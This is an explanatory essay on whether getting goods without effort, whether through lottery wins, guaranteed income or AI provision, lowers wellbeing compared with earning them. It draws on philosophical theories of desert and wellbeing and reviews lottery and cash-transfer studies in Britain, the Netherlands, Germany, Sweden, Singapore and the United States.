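# Does getting things without effort make people worse off than earning them? Evidence from windfalls, psychology and AI

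## What it means for a good to be unearned, effortless or achieved

People get the things they want by working for them, by luck, as gifts, or by asking someone else to supply them. Philosophers of wellbeing ask whether how a person gets something affects how much it benefits them, and economists and psychologists have gathered evidence from lottery winners, trials that give people cash, and experiments on effort. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical, because it can write an essay or compose a song on request with almost no work from the person who wanted it. This can be called "effortless provision". The term is narrower than "unearned good", which covers anything a person has without having done anything to deserve or produce it, such as a lottery prize.

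Suppose four neighbours own identical wooden rowing boats, of a kind one person can build by hand over a winter. One built hers. Another bought his with savings from his wages. A third bought hers with a lottery prize. The fourth asked a machine for a boat, and the machine built and delivered it.

### Desert, effort and skill

Most people would say that the builder earned her boat and the machine's user did not. The word "earned" combines three questions: whether the owner deserved the boat, whether getting it took effort, and whether the owner's skill produced it.

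To say that someone deserves a thing is to say that some feature of the person makes it fitting for them to have it. Philosophers distinguish this from entitlement, which depends on the rules of an institution. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry, a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and caring one. The vicious grandchild is legally entitled to the money but does not deserve it. The lottery winner is in a similar position, though she isn't vicious. The lottery's rules entitle her to the prize, and the sale entitles her to the boat, but nothing she did or was makes it fitting for her to have either.

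However, people can deserve things without effort. Some philosophers have held that people can deserve something only on the basis of something they are responsible for. Critics have replied, for example, that diners poisoned by a careless restaurant deserve compensation even though they did nothing to cause the poisoning. Likewise, if a reckless driver had crushed the old boat of the machine's user and then ordered him a new one from the machine, the user would deserve the new boat without having made any effort. Effort does not guarantee desert either, since a thief who spends months planning to steal a boat does not deserve it.

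Effort also differs from skill. A beginner can work all winter on a boat that leaks, while a master can build a sound one in two weeks without much strain. Philosophers disagree about which builder deserves more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because some accounts base desert on effort and others on performance.

| Owner | Deserved the boat? | Made an effort? | Did the owner's skill produce it? |
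|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Yes, through work on the boat | Yes, on the boat | Yes |
| Wage earner | Yes, through work at a job | Yes, on something else | No, though it may have produced the wages |
| Lottery winner | No, though entitled to it | Hardly any | No |
| Machine's user | Not through any work | Hardly any | No, apart from describing what he wanted |

If an achievement is a result that a person brings about by competently doing something difficult, only the builder has achieved the boat. The wage earner may have achieved a good deal at work, but someone else built the boat.

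The last two rows of the table look almost the same, but the difference between them affects how far the older evidence applies. The lottery winner received money. She still had to decide that she wanted a boat more than a holiday, and she could have spent the prize on timber and tools and built one over the winter. The machine's user received the boat itself, so he had no reason to build one. A study of lottery winners therefore tests what happens when people get resources they did nothing to deserve, but not what happens when they have something done for them that they might have done themselves.

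How well the machine served its user also depends on whether he had an outcome goal or a process goal. An outcome goal, such as having a boat to fish from, is met once the result exists, whoever produces it. A process goal, such as building a boat with one's own hands, includes doing the work oneself. The machine can fully meet the first goal by supplying a boat, but it can only help with the second, for example by teaching the person to cut a joint or by holding the other end of a plank. People do not always say which kind of goal they have, and they may not know. Someone who says "I want a wooden boat" may mostly want to spend evenings building one.

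### What three theories of wellbeing predict

In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is what is good for that person in itself, rather than merely useful for getting something else. A boat contributes to its owner's wellbeing through what it brings, such as afternoons on the water, a fulfilled wish or perhaps a piece of work well done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sets out the standard division into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, which disagree about which of these things are good in themselves.

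Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, the four neighbours are equally well off if they feel equally good over their whole lives. The builder is better off only if her winter of work, with the pride that followed, felt better on balance than how the others spent theirs, which is an empirical question.

Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. All four wanted a boat, so all four gain. The builder gains more if she also wanted to build one, and the machine's user has missed something only if he wanted to build one too.

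Objective list theorists hold that some things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If achievement is on the list, the builder has a good that her neighbours did not get from their boats, even if all four are equally cheerful and contented. The psychologist Martin Seligman put accomplishment on his own list, but philosophers dispute whether it belongs on such a list.

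Each view has a well-known difficulty that bears on getting things without effort. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated unaware of the deception. Many people would refuse to plug in. Desire theorists can explain this, because these people want to write the novel and a hallucination of writing it does not satisfy that want. The boat machine, unlike Nozick's, makes a real product. But a real novel from a machine would still not satisfy a person who wanted to *have written* one, because they wanted to be its author.

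Desire theories of wellbeing have trouble with wants that a supplier creates. Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which a free and unlimited supply then satisfies. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, taking the drug would make a person better off. Some theorists avoid this result by giving priority to people's wishes about their lives as a whole, and most people do not wish to be addicts. This solution would also apply to a machine that created a new want each day in order to satisfy it.

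Objective list theories are often criticized as elitist because they count things as good for people who neither like nor want them. Hybrid theories address this objection by counting a listed good as a benefit only when the person also enjoys or wants it. On this view, a builder who hated every hour of the work and never wanted to build anything gets no benefit from the achievement itself.

### How researchers measure wellbeing

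Surveys rely on what people report, because they cannot observe any of this directly. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's guidelines for national statistics offices, divides subjective well-being into three components. A companion chapter, *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), supplies the questions.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. The recommended question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. Affect is how a person feels from moment to moment, and the questions ask how much of the previous day the person felt happy, worried, calm or sad. Purpose in life is a person's report that what they do is worthwhile and has a point. Because the purpose question is about activities, not possessions, it is the most likely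 of the three to show a difference between building a boat and being given one. An optional item asks more directly about achievement, through agreement with the statement "Most days I get a sense of accomplishment from what I do."

*Converting MHa and SWB to WELLBYs* (2025), by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charitable programmes by their effects on wellbeing, pairs each measure of wellbeing with a theory of it. Questions about feelings fit hedonism best, life satisfaction fits desire theories, and purpose fits some version of the objective list. The last pairing is loose because a survey records whether people *feel* that what they do is worthwhile, while an objective list theorist who values achievement cares whether they really achieved something.

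The measures can give different results because they cover different things over different periods. If an interviewer called on the builder the day after she split a plank she had spent a week shaping, she would report feeling dreadful yesterday, but her sense that the work is worthwhile might be as strong as ever, and her satisfaction with life as a whole might not have changed. The machine's user, interviewed the day after his first sunny Sunday on the water, would report a lovely yesterday and perhaps no change in how worthwhile his activities are. In its guidelines, the OECD advises interviewers to accept answers about an untypical day. It therefore recommends the questions about yesterday's feelings only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, where untypical days average out. People also use the 0 to 10 scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 6. The OECD still judges the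 data meaningful, and in a trial, random assignment should spread generous and harsh scorers across both groups.

### What an effect of 0.1 or 0.4 SD means

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the SD. The Happier Lives Institute puts the typical SD at about 2 points on a 0 to 10 question about how good one's life is, so an effect of 0.1 SD is about 0.2 points and an effect of 0.4 SD is about 0.8 points.

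Suppose the machine gives boats to 100 people chosen at random from 200 who don't own one. A year later, life satisfaction averages 7.2 among the new owners and 7.0 among the others. With an SD of 2, that difference is an effect of 0.1 SD. It could arise if 20 of the 100 owners answered one point higher than they would have without the boat and the other 80 answered the same. For an effect of 0.4 SD, 80 owners would have to answer one point higher. But we can't tell from the average how many owners gained or lost. If 40 went up a point and 20 went down a point, the effect would still be 0.1 SD, and a fifth of the owners would be worse off for having the boat.

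The "common language effect size", one of the measures that the simulation study *Not normal* compares, is another way to express these effects. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other. With no effect, it is 50%. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of *d* SD gives a chance of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 53% for 0.1 SD and 61% for 0.4 SD, so even with the larger effect, a randomly chosen person without a boat would be happier than a randomly chosen person with one about 39% of the time.

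By a widely used convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are arbitrary, and an effect labelled small can still be important. The statistical primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with an effect of only 0.1 SD. How long an effect lasts also matters. A gain of 0.8 points that vanishes after three months adds up to the same total as a gain of 0.2 points that lasts a year.

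Effects can also differ considerably between measures in the same trial. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found that monthly payments to people in Germany raised life satisfaction by 0.43 SD and purpose in life by 0.25 SD.

### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The claim that getting things without effort is bad for people has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that being given something adds less to a person's wellbeing than achieving it would have. The strong form is that being given it leaves the person worse off than before. If the machine's user goes from 7.0 to 7.2 on life satisfaction after getting the boat, but would have reached 7.5 by building one, only the weak form is true of him. If he drops to 6.8, the strong form is true as well.

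To support the weak form, a study would have to compare people who receive a thing with people who achieve the same thing, and assign them to the two groups at random. Otherwise, the boat builders are likely to be people with free evenings and a liking for tools, who might well have been happier anyway. The comparison should also include people who start building and give up. Suppose finishing a boat raises life satisfaction by 0.6 points, abandoning one lowers it by 0.2, and half of all beginners finish. The average beginner then gains 0.2 points, the same as the machine's user. In that case, finishing a boat is better than being given one, but trying to build one is no better on average. For a neighbour who would never have tried, the realistic alternative to the machine's boat was no boat.

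The strong form needs a different comparison, between people who receive something and similar people who do not, with a follow-up long enough for the novelty to wear off. Evidence for it would be that the recipients became worse off than the others and stayed that way. Lottery studies and cash trials can test this for money, because they compare winners or recipients with people who won or received less or nothing. They provide much less evidence on the weak form, since they seldom include a group that earned the same sum by working.

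Surveys cannot settle the weak form for everyone, because a philosopher who thinks achievement is good in itself will accept that form even if the builder and the machine's user answer every question identically. This view of achievement does not support the strong form, because a person who never built boats loses no achievement by being given one.

The strong form of the claim is most plausible where provision replaces something a person was already doing. Suppose a retired carpenter has built a boat every winter for twenty years and now asks a machine for one each spring. He has as many boats as before but has lost the winters in the shed, the practice that kept his hands skilled, and the visits from friends who helped with the planking. A study that recorded only whether he got his boat would miss these losses, so a fair test of the strong form has to track what people stop doing once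 a machine does it for them.

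## Lottery winners

It is hard to learn how money affects wellbeing by comparing rich and poor people, because health, temperament and upbringing affect both income and happiness. Lotteries avoid this problem because, among players with the same number of tickets in the same draw, chance alone decides who wins and how much. Winners and losers should therefore have been similar in health and happiness before the draw, so if they differ years later, the money is the most likely cause. Economists call this a natural experiment, because an ordinary process sorts people into groups at random, as a researcher would in a trial.

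Lotteries are useful for studying whether unearned goods cause harm, because winners do almost nothing to get their prizes, and the prizes can be far larger than any research budget would allow. But comparing winners with other players is only fair if they bought the same number of tickets, and for decades most researchers did not know how many tickets anyone had bought.

### The winners and accident victims of 1978

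The best-known study is *Lottery winners and accident victims*, by the psychologists Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978). They interviewed 22 people who had won major lottery prizes, 22 controls who had not, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Asked how happy they were at present, the winners averaged 4.00 out of 5, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners also reported less pleasure in everyday activities than the controls, averaging 3.33 against 3.82, a statistically significant difference. The psychologists had predicted both results from the theory that people get used to good fortune and that ordinary pleasures seem weaker after a great one.

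The accident victims rated their happiness about a point lower than the winners did, though people often retell the study as if the two groups had ended up equally happy. Surprisingly, winning a fortune seemed to add little happiness, and it might even have made breakfast or a chat with a friend less enjoyable. If it did, the study would support the strong form of the claim, that an unearned good can leave people worse off than before.

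The study could not establish this, mainly because it was so small. With 22 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect is nearly 0.9 SD, which is above the usual threshold for a large effect. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would take about 400 people in each group. The winners rated their present happiness 0.18 points higher than the controls did. If the SD was about one point, as it was for a similar question in a later survey in Singapore, the results are consistent with winners being anywhere from 0.4 points less happy than the controls to 0.8 points happier.

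The two groups may also have differed before anyone won anything. The economists Kim and Oswald (2020), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, point out that 32% of the winners (seven of 22) had no educational qualifications, against 18% of the controls (four of 22), and that the psychologists did not adjust for such differences statistically. Only 52% of the winners agreed to take part, and nobody knows how the others felt. Kim and Oswald suspect that those who took part were unusual in being happy to give an interview. The psychologists interviewed all the winners within a year and a half of their win, so they could not observe any benefit or harm that took longer to appear.

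One of their lesser-known findings is that 13 of the 22 winners felt they had in some way deserved to win, though in the philosophers' sense they were only entitled to the prize. If unearned goods feel hollow because their owners know they did nothing to get them, that explanation does not apply to these 13 winners, because the prize did not seem unearned to them.

### Following winners from year to year

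Later researchers used panel surveys, which interview the same people every year, to compare winners before and after their wins. Gardner and Oswald (2006), in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, used a British panel to study 137 wins of £1,000 or more. The median win was just under £2,000 and the largest was £117,000. The study measured mental strain with the General Health Questionnaire, which has twelve questions on topics such as lost sleep, worry and whether people feel useful. Scores run from 0 to 36, and lower scores mean less strain.

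In the year of the win, the winners' strain rose by about half a point more than that of people who had won little or nothing, but there were so few winners that this may have been noise. But from two years before the win to two years after, the winners' strain fell by 1.22 points, while the other groups' strain rose slightly. The difference of 1.4 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. For comparison, Gardner and Oswald cite estimates that being widowed raises strain by about 5 points.

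They could not explain the delay. They thought that winning might be disruptive at first, or that people might save the money and benefit only when they spent it. If money was the cause, one would expect larger prizes to bring larger improvements. They found no sign of this within the group of 137, although the group was probably too small to show it.

*Winning big but feeling no better* (Apouey and Clark, 2015) used the same British survey over a longer period, with more than 11,000 observations of winners. Larger wins went with better mental health but also with more smoking and social drinking, and general health did not change. Apouey and Clark suggest that the gain in mental health and the damage from worse habits may have offset each other. If so, the winners felt better while doing things that were bad for them, which a hedonist and an objective list theorist would judge differently.

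The Dutch Postcode Lottery allows a clean test because each week it picks a postcode at random, with 19 households on average, and awards cash and a new BMW to the players who live there. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008) found in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* that the prizes were worth about eight months of income on average. Six months later, the winning households were no happier than others, and their neighbours who had won nothing were no less happy. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Kuhn et al. (2011)* lists an average of 7.06 on a ten-step happiness scale for 223 winners and 7.02 for 301 players who had not won. The difference is close to zero, but if the standard deviation was about 2 points, a true gain of 0.3 points would still fit these figures. Six months may also have been too soon to see a gain, given the two-year delay in Britain.

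Researchers in Germany found a delay too. The World Database of Happiness' entry *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)* covers 198 winners in two groups, who won about €1,700 and €31,500 on average. Between the year before the win and six months after it, the large winners' life satisfaction changed by 0.24 points less than the small winners', and after eighteen months the gap was 0.28 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. The winners took almost three years to enjoy their money. Economists have modelled such a delay as unease about money that people do not think they deserve, which lasts until they come to feel they deserve it. On that model, the 13 winners who told the psychologists in 1978 that they deserved their prize had quickly come to feel that way.

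The same two economists, Oswald and Winkelmann, later reached a more positive conclusion in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* (2019), using German data that included more large winners than most earlier studies had. They found that wins raised people's satisfaction with their income and with their lives, especially when the wins were big.

The clearest sign of harm in these panel studies also comes from Germany. Raschke (2019), in *Unexpected windfalls, education, and mental health*, followed winners between 2000 and 2011. Among people with little education and little financial knowledge, mental health got worse immediately after a large win, even though they said they were happier. This supports the strong form of the claim, but only for one group and one measure over a short period. Managing a large sum may be a strain for someone who has never had one. If so, the harm would not carry over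 to a machine that simply delivered a boat.

### Lottery-ticket bias

Most of these researchers did not know how much winners had spent on tickets. Kim and Oswald argue that this makes windfalls look less beneficial than they are, and call the error lottery-ticket bias.

People with larger lottery winnings have probably spent more on tickets, because the chance of winning rises with the number of tickets. Suppose a lottery pays out half of what it takes in, as the British one does. On average, a player who spends $100 a year on tickets wins $50 and ends up $50 poorer, while a player who spends $2,000 wins $1,000 and ends up $1,000 poorer. A researcher who sees only the winnings will record that the second player had a windfall twenty times as large and will expect her to be happier, even though she lost more money.

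The size of the error follows from a standard formula for what happens when a statistical model leaves out a relevant variable:

*estimated effect of winnings = true effect of winnings + (effect of ticket spending × extra spending that goes with extra winnings)*

People who spend more on lottery tickets tend to be less satisfied, and they also tend to win more. An estimate that doesn't account for ticket spending will therefore understate the effect of winning on satisfaction. If the true effect is small, the estimate may be zero or negative.

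To test this, Kim and Oswald persuaded the organisers of a monthly survey of older people in Singapore to add questions about lottery spending and winnings over the previous twelve months. Singaporeans spend more per head on lotteries than people in any other country. The final sample had 5,626 people with an average age of about 60, and just over half of them had played during the year. The average player spent 1,687 Singapore dollars (about US$1,200) and won 353.

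The economists then estimated how life satisfaction, on a five-point scale, varied with the logarithm of winnings, controlling for factors such as age, education and income. When they left out ticket spending, the coefficient on winnings was −0.0010, not significantly different from zero, which matches the older finding that winners are no more satisfied than anyone else. When they added ticket spending and whether the person had played at all, the coefficient rose to 0.0031 and was significant at the 5% level. For happiness over the past 30 days, the coefficient rose from 0.0001 to 0.0062.

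Part of this change comes from including people who never played. They were more satisfied on average (3.57) than players (3.47), and the first calculation grouped them with players who had lost. That by itself makes winning look worse, since every winner is a player. When Kim and Oswald left out non-players, the coefficient for life satisfaction was positive but not significant (0.0014) before they accounted for ticket spending, and 0.0030 after. For happiness, the coefficient among players was already significant without ticket spending and rose only from 0.0051 to 0.0063. Ignoring ticket spending therefore biases the results in the direction Kim and Oswald expected, but among players the bias is smaller than the headline change suggests.

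The coefficients are tiny. Taken literally, 0.0031 means that a prize ten times as large adds 0.007 points to life satisfaction. Kim and Oswald also compared people by the size of their prize, which gives a better sense of scale. The table shows how much happier winners in each band were than people who had won nothing, after the same adjustments. The happiness question had six answers, from "none of the time" to "all of the time", and scores had an SD of about one point.

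| Total winnings in the past year (Singapore dollars) | Difference in happiness (points) |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.52 |
| Over 10,000 | 0.66 |

The steady rise is consistent with the money itself making people happier. But few people won the larger amounts, so those estimates are imprecise. Life satisfaction rose by 0.26 points in the highest band, which was not significantly different from zero.

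Kim and Oswald acknowledge that lottery-ticket bias cannot explain the disappointing result of the 1978 study, because the winners won so much that the cost of their tickets hardly mattered. It does not explain the Dutch result either, because Kuhn and his colleagues knew how many tickets people had bought. Kim and Oswald suggest that the Dutch prizes may have been too small, and that sharing them with neighbours may have made a difference.

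### Large prizes in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from Sweden, where the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed people who had played one of two lotteries years earlier. Kombi players subscribe to monthly tickets, while winners of the Triss scratch card draw their prize on television. The economists solved the ticket problem by comparing only people who had had the same chance of winning. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020) describes the method. For Kombi, they matched each large winner with four players of the same age and sex who had held the same number of tickets that month and won nothing. For Triss, they compared people who had drawn from the same set of prizes, some of whom won a few thousand dollars and others several hundred thousand.

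The economists also guarded against several weaknesses of the 1978 study. The invitation letter did not mention the lottery, so winners had no cue to think about their luck. Of the 4,820 people in the survey population, 69% responded, and large winners were as likely to respond as others. The economists published their analysis plan before they saw the answers.

According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research, where Lindqvist is a professor, 3,334 people took part in the survey in autumn 2016, and just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor (in 2011 prices). Large winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and remained so more than ten years after the win. They were also slightly happier, but that difference was not statistically significant.

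Most of the Swedish winners still had a significant part of their prize ten years later, contrary to the popular belief that lottery winners squander the money and end up miserable. They were also more satisfied with their finances, by 0.067 SD for every $100,000 won, according to Östling and colleagues. This makes the Singaporean result, a gain of more than 0.6 SD in happiness from a prize of a little over US$7,000, hard to believe. In Sweden, $100,000 raised even satisfaction with money by only about a tenth as much. The few large winners in Singapore probably exaggerate the effect, although the Swedish data support its direction.

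The benefits were mostly financial. Large winners were no more satisfied with their health or with their friends and family. Östling and colleagues also looked for the worse habits that Apouey and Clark had reported in Britain and found no change in smoking, drinking, exercise or diet. Their estimates rule out changes of more than 0.05 SD per $100,000. However, they measured habits 5 to 22 years after the win, so they could have missed changes that lasted only a year or two.

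Many of the large winners cut their working hours modestly, spreading the cuts over many years, and Lindqvist suggests this may be one reason they were more satisfied. *Inheritance and Labor Supply* (Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues, 2026) found that people in Switzerland also earn less after an inheritance, but that the drop is smaller than after a lottery win of similar size, probably because heirs partly expect the money. Whether working less makes people worse off depends on what they gave up. The Swedish winners chose which hours to drop, presumably the ones they liked least.

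### Satisfied but not happier?

Lindqvist suggests that people answer a question about happiness according to how they feel at the moment, while satisfaction is more about "having what you think you can demand of life". If so, a windfall improves people's judgement of their lives without making everyday life more pleasant. A wellbeing researcher writing in The Conversation draws a similar conclusion and links it to earlier American research, in which people's evaluations of their lives kept rising with income after their day-to-day feelings had levelled off.

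The contrast between life satisfaction and happiness in the Swedish results should be treated with caution. The happiness question asked, "All in all, how happy would you say you are?" That is closer to a judgement of one's life than to a report of yesterday's feelings, so it is not a good measure of affect. The lack of a significant effect on happiness also does not show that there was no effect. In an interview with Stockholm University, the researchers said that happiness tended to rise too, but that they could not distinguish the rise from zero. The happiness question in Singapore was closer to affect, since it asked how much of the past 30 days people had been happy, and winnings there had a larger effect on happiness than on life satisfaction. The Swedish results do support the narrower conclusion that large prizes have a lasting effect on life satisfaction and that any effect on happiness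 is too small or too variable for a survey of this size to detect.

None of these researchers reported separately on purpose in life. The mental health measures did include a few related questions, such as the British one about playing a useful part in things and a Swedish one about feeling important. The Swedish winners' overall mental health did not improve substantially.

Even where money helped, the effect was small for the amount won. According to the Stockholm interview, an unmarried person would have to win several million to close the happiness gap with married people. Marriage may not cause that gap, since happier people may be more likely to marry.

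### Prize money and ready-made goods

The evidence from lotteries is fairly clear that unearned money does not usually make people worse off, and that large sums leave them somewhat more satisfied for a decade or more. The exceptions are strain during the first year or so and a fall in mental health among less educated winners in Raschke's study.

None of the researchers tested the weak form directly. Östling and colleagues came closest, by comparing the effects of prizes on health with the ordinary relationship between income and health. People with $10,000 more in annual household income rated their health about 0.08 SD higher. When the economists converted prizes into a yearly income spread over twenty years, an extra $10,000 a year went with a gain of only about 0.02 SD. This gap doesn't show that earned money does people more good, because illness also stops people from earning, which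 would produce the same pattern even if earned and unearned money had identical effects. The economists think this is a plausible reason for the gap.

Prize money is also only a means to other things, unlike a ready-made good. According to an article in The Conversation, British people who won £500 or more became more likely to work for themselves, so the windfall gave them a way into effort they chose. The overwhelming majority of the Dutch winners who got a BMW turned it into cash, treating even a finished product as a means.

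*Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* used lotteries for games consoles as a natural experiment. In ordinary comparisons, people who played more video games were in some cases more distressed. But winning a Nintendo Switch lottery reduced psychological distress by between 0.16 and 0.18 standard deviations, compared with entering and losing. The winners benefited from something they wanted and got by luck, though they still had to play the games themselves. A console is therefore not a close parallel to a machine that writes a person's novel.

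Lotteries also change the circumstances of one household at a time, so the winners' colleagues went on working and their employers still had jobs for them. The Swedish winners were 48 years old on average when they won, so most had already learned a trade and made friends at work. The typical large prize in Kombi was about $150,000, or roughly $9,000 a year over twenty years, so most winners still needed a salary. Lottery studies therefore can't show how people would fare if nobody around them needed to work, or if they had reached the age of twenty without ever having a reason to become good at anything.

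## Guaranteed income and inherited wealth

Lottery winners get their money in one payment and have to decide what to do with all of it. People on a guaranteed income receive the same sum every month, whether or not they work and whatever they spend it on. Researchers can also choose the recipients themselves, at random, so they can survey everyone before the payments start and do not have to rely on people who buy lottery tickets.

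Two recent trials, one in Germany and one in the United States, paid adults aged 21 to 40 similar amounts for three years. The German recipients became clearly more satisfied with their lives and remained so after the payments stopped, while the American recipients felt better for about a year. Neither trial supports the strong claim that unearned goods leave people worse off, but it is not obvious why the results were so different.

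### The German trial

In August 2020 the German charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income"), which raises its money from private donors and supports basic income as a policy, announced that it would pay a group of people 1,200 euros a month for three years. More than two million people registered. Bohmann and colleagues, who designed the trial, limited it to people who lived alone and had a net income of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month. They excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits, because the state would have cut those benefits by up to the full amount of the payments. The payments were tax-free and raised recipients' household income by 46% to 110%.

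To make recipients and controls similar from the start, the researchers sorted people who had completed a first survey into blocks of 32 with similar answers about their wellbeing, finances, background and politics. They picked two recipients at random from each of 53 blocks, plus one extra from a single block, for a total of 107. After a few withdrawals, 1,580 others served as controls and received only small fees for answering surveys. Everyone received an online questionnaire every six months during the three years, and again 6 and 18 months after the last payment.

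The table shows how much more the recipients' scores had improved than the controls' since the first survey, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | During the payments | 6 months after | 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Purpose in life | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| The three combined | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Satisfaction with income | 0.55 | 0.14* | 0.13* |
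| Satisfaction with work | 0.14* | 0.12* | 0.22* |

*Not statistically significant.

Across the two later surveys, the combined gain averaged 91% of its size during the payments. The life satisfaction score mixes a general question with questions about areas such as health, sleep and leisure. On the general question alone, which is closest to what lottery researchers ask, the gain during the payments was 0.35 SD.

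Satisfaction with income showed a gain of 0.68 SD after six months, but this had halved by the end of the three years and mostly disappeared once the money stopped. Satisfaction with work showed almost no gain for a year and a half, then a gain of about 0.24 SD.

Bohmann and colleagues think the broader gains lasted because recipients used the money to change how they lived. They saved about 455 euros a month more than the control group, over a third of the payment, and gave 89 euros more to charities, family and friends. They also spent more on travel and 1.3 more hours a week with friends. On one of two estimates, they slept about 20 minutes longer a night. The explanation is plausible, since savings, friendships and sleeping habits can last after the payments end. But the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and cause and effect may run both ways, because contented people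 probably sleep better and see more of their friends.

Recipients also scored 0.32 SD higher on how autonomous they felt. Autonomy, the sense that one's actions are one's own choice, is one of the basic needs that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. At the end of the trial, the researchers asked recipients to describe the money's effect in their own words. Of the 107, 72% mentioned financial security, 25% mentioned greater freedom of choice, and 8% wrote that the money had made no difference.

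Very few recipients gave up work. In *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) used survey answers and official records, and found no effect on whether people had a job or how often they changed jobs. They found a small shift towards part-time work, which could be due to chance, and slightly more enrolment in training or education. The late rise in work satisfaction therefore did not come from many people moving to better jobs. Perhaps people like a job more when they could afford to leave it.

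### How reliable are the German results?

Because there were only 107 recipients, Bohmann and colleagues checked whether the result could be due to chance. They used a computer to reassign the payments at random within each block many times, and counted how often a difference as large as the real one appeared. For the combined measure, it practically never did. The size of the gain is still uncertain because the group was small. Eighteen months after the payments ended, the combined gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.57 SD, so it may have shrunk by more than half or not at all.

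The result for purpose in life is weaker than it looks in the table. The recipients started 0.13 SD below the controls on this question, and the researchers compared how much each group changed. If the starting gap was partly due to chance, for instance because a few recipients filled in the first survey on a bad day, it would have narrowed even without the payments. Comparing the two groups' scores during the payments gives a difference of 0.12 SD, which is just short of statistical significance. The true effect is probably between 0.12 and 0.25 SD.

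The controls may also have become unhappier, because they knew from the public announcement about the 1,200 euros they had missed. About half of the measured gain in purpose in life came from a fall among the controls, though their mental health hardly changed. Bohmann and colleagues found similar trends in life satisfaction among the controls and participants in a large national survey, which suggests that disappointment was not the cause. However, that comparison covered only satisfaction, not purpose.

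All the wellbeing results are self-reports, and the recipients knew that their money came from an organisation that favours basic income. They may have overstated their wellbeing out of gratitude or to help the cause. However, they were no keener than the controls on a basic income for all citizens, and their answers about work agreed with official records. That is only partly reassuring, because it is easier to exaggerate satisfaction than employment. The researchers had planned an independent check by measuring cortisol, a stress hormone, in hair, but too few people provided samples. They had not listed the survey measures of wellbeing in the plan they registered before the trial, although they report every such measure from the first questionnaire, which they completed before choosing the recipients.

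The gain is also surprisingly large. Each recipient got a total of 43,200 euros (about $50,000). Bohmann and colleagues cite an estimate from the Swedish lottery survey that $100,000 raises life satisfaction by 0.034 SD. At that rate, $50,000 would add less than 0.02 SD, about a twentieth of the German gain. The gap may be partly because the Swedish winners answered years after their win, and partly because a lump sum differs from a dependable monthly income. But it is also a reason to expect a smaller effect if the German trial were repeated.

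### The American trial

The American trial was much larger. The research organisation OpenResearch helped two non-profits pay 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while 2,000 controls got $50 a month. Recruitment letters offered "$50 or more", so the controls did not learn about the larger payment from them. Participants' households averaged three members and an income of about $29,900 a year, which the larger payment raised by around 40%.

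Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that in the first year recipients were much less stressed and distressed than the controls, and less likely to have trouble affording food. By the second year, the differences in mental health had disappeared. Over the whole trial, the results rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance to give more weight to later surveys, so the first year counts for at most a fifth of that average. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found the same pattern for wellbeing, which was higher among recipients in the first year and then returned to the controls' level.

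Unlike the Germans, the Americans worked less, by one to two hours a week on average, and their labour market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Most of the freed time went to leisure. Excluding the payments, recipients' income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group's, and the gap grew during the trial. Vivalt and colleagues tested whether the money helped people hold out for better jobs, but found no improvement in job quality.

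Working less is not necessarily a loss. In *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* (Karoub, 2024), a University of Michigan news article, Miller says that recipients value time away from work and that buying this time is a reasonable use of the money. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) describes recipients as having more say over their lives, including where they lived and which jobs they took. It also lists problems that $1,000 a month could not solve, such as chronic illness, lack of childcare and expensive housing.

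Most other American trials that Miller and colleagues review also found little effect on health. Payments of $333 a month to low-income mothers in four cities made little difference to the mothers' health, and payments of about $500 a month in Compton, California, had no significant effect on mental health. In Los Angeles, people who received $1,000 a month for 15 months reported worse mental and physical health than the controls. This would support the strong form of the claim, but few participants answered the surveys and the response rate differed greatly between the two groups, so the people who answered may not have been comparable.

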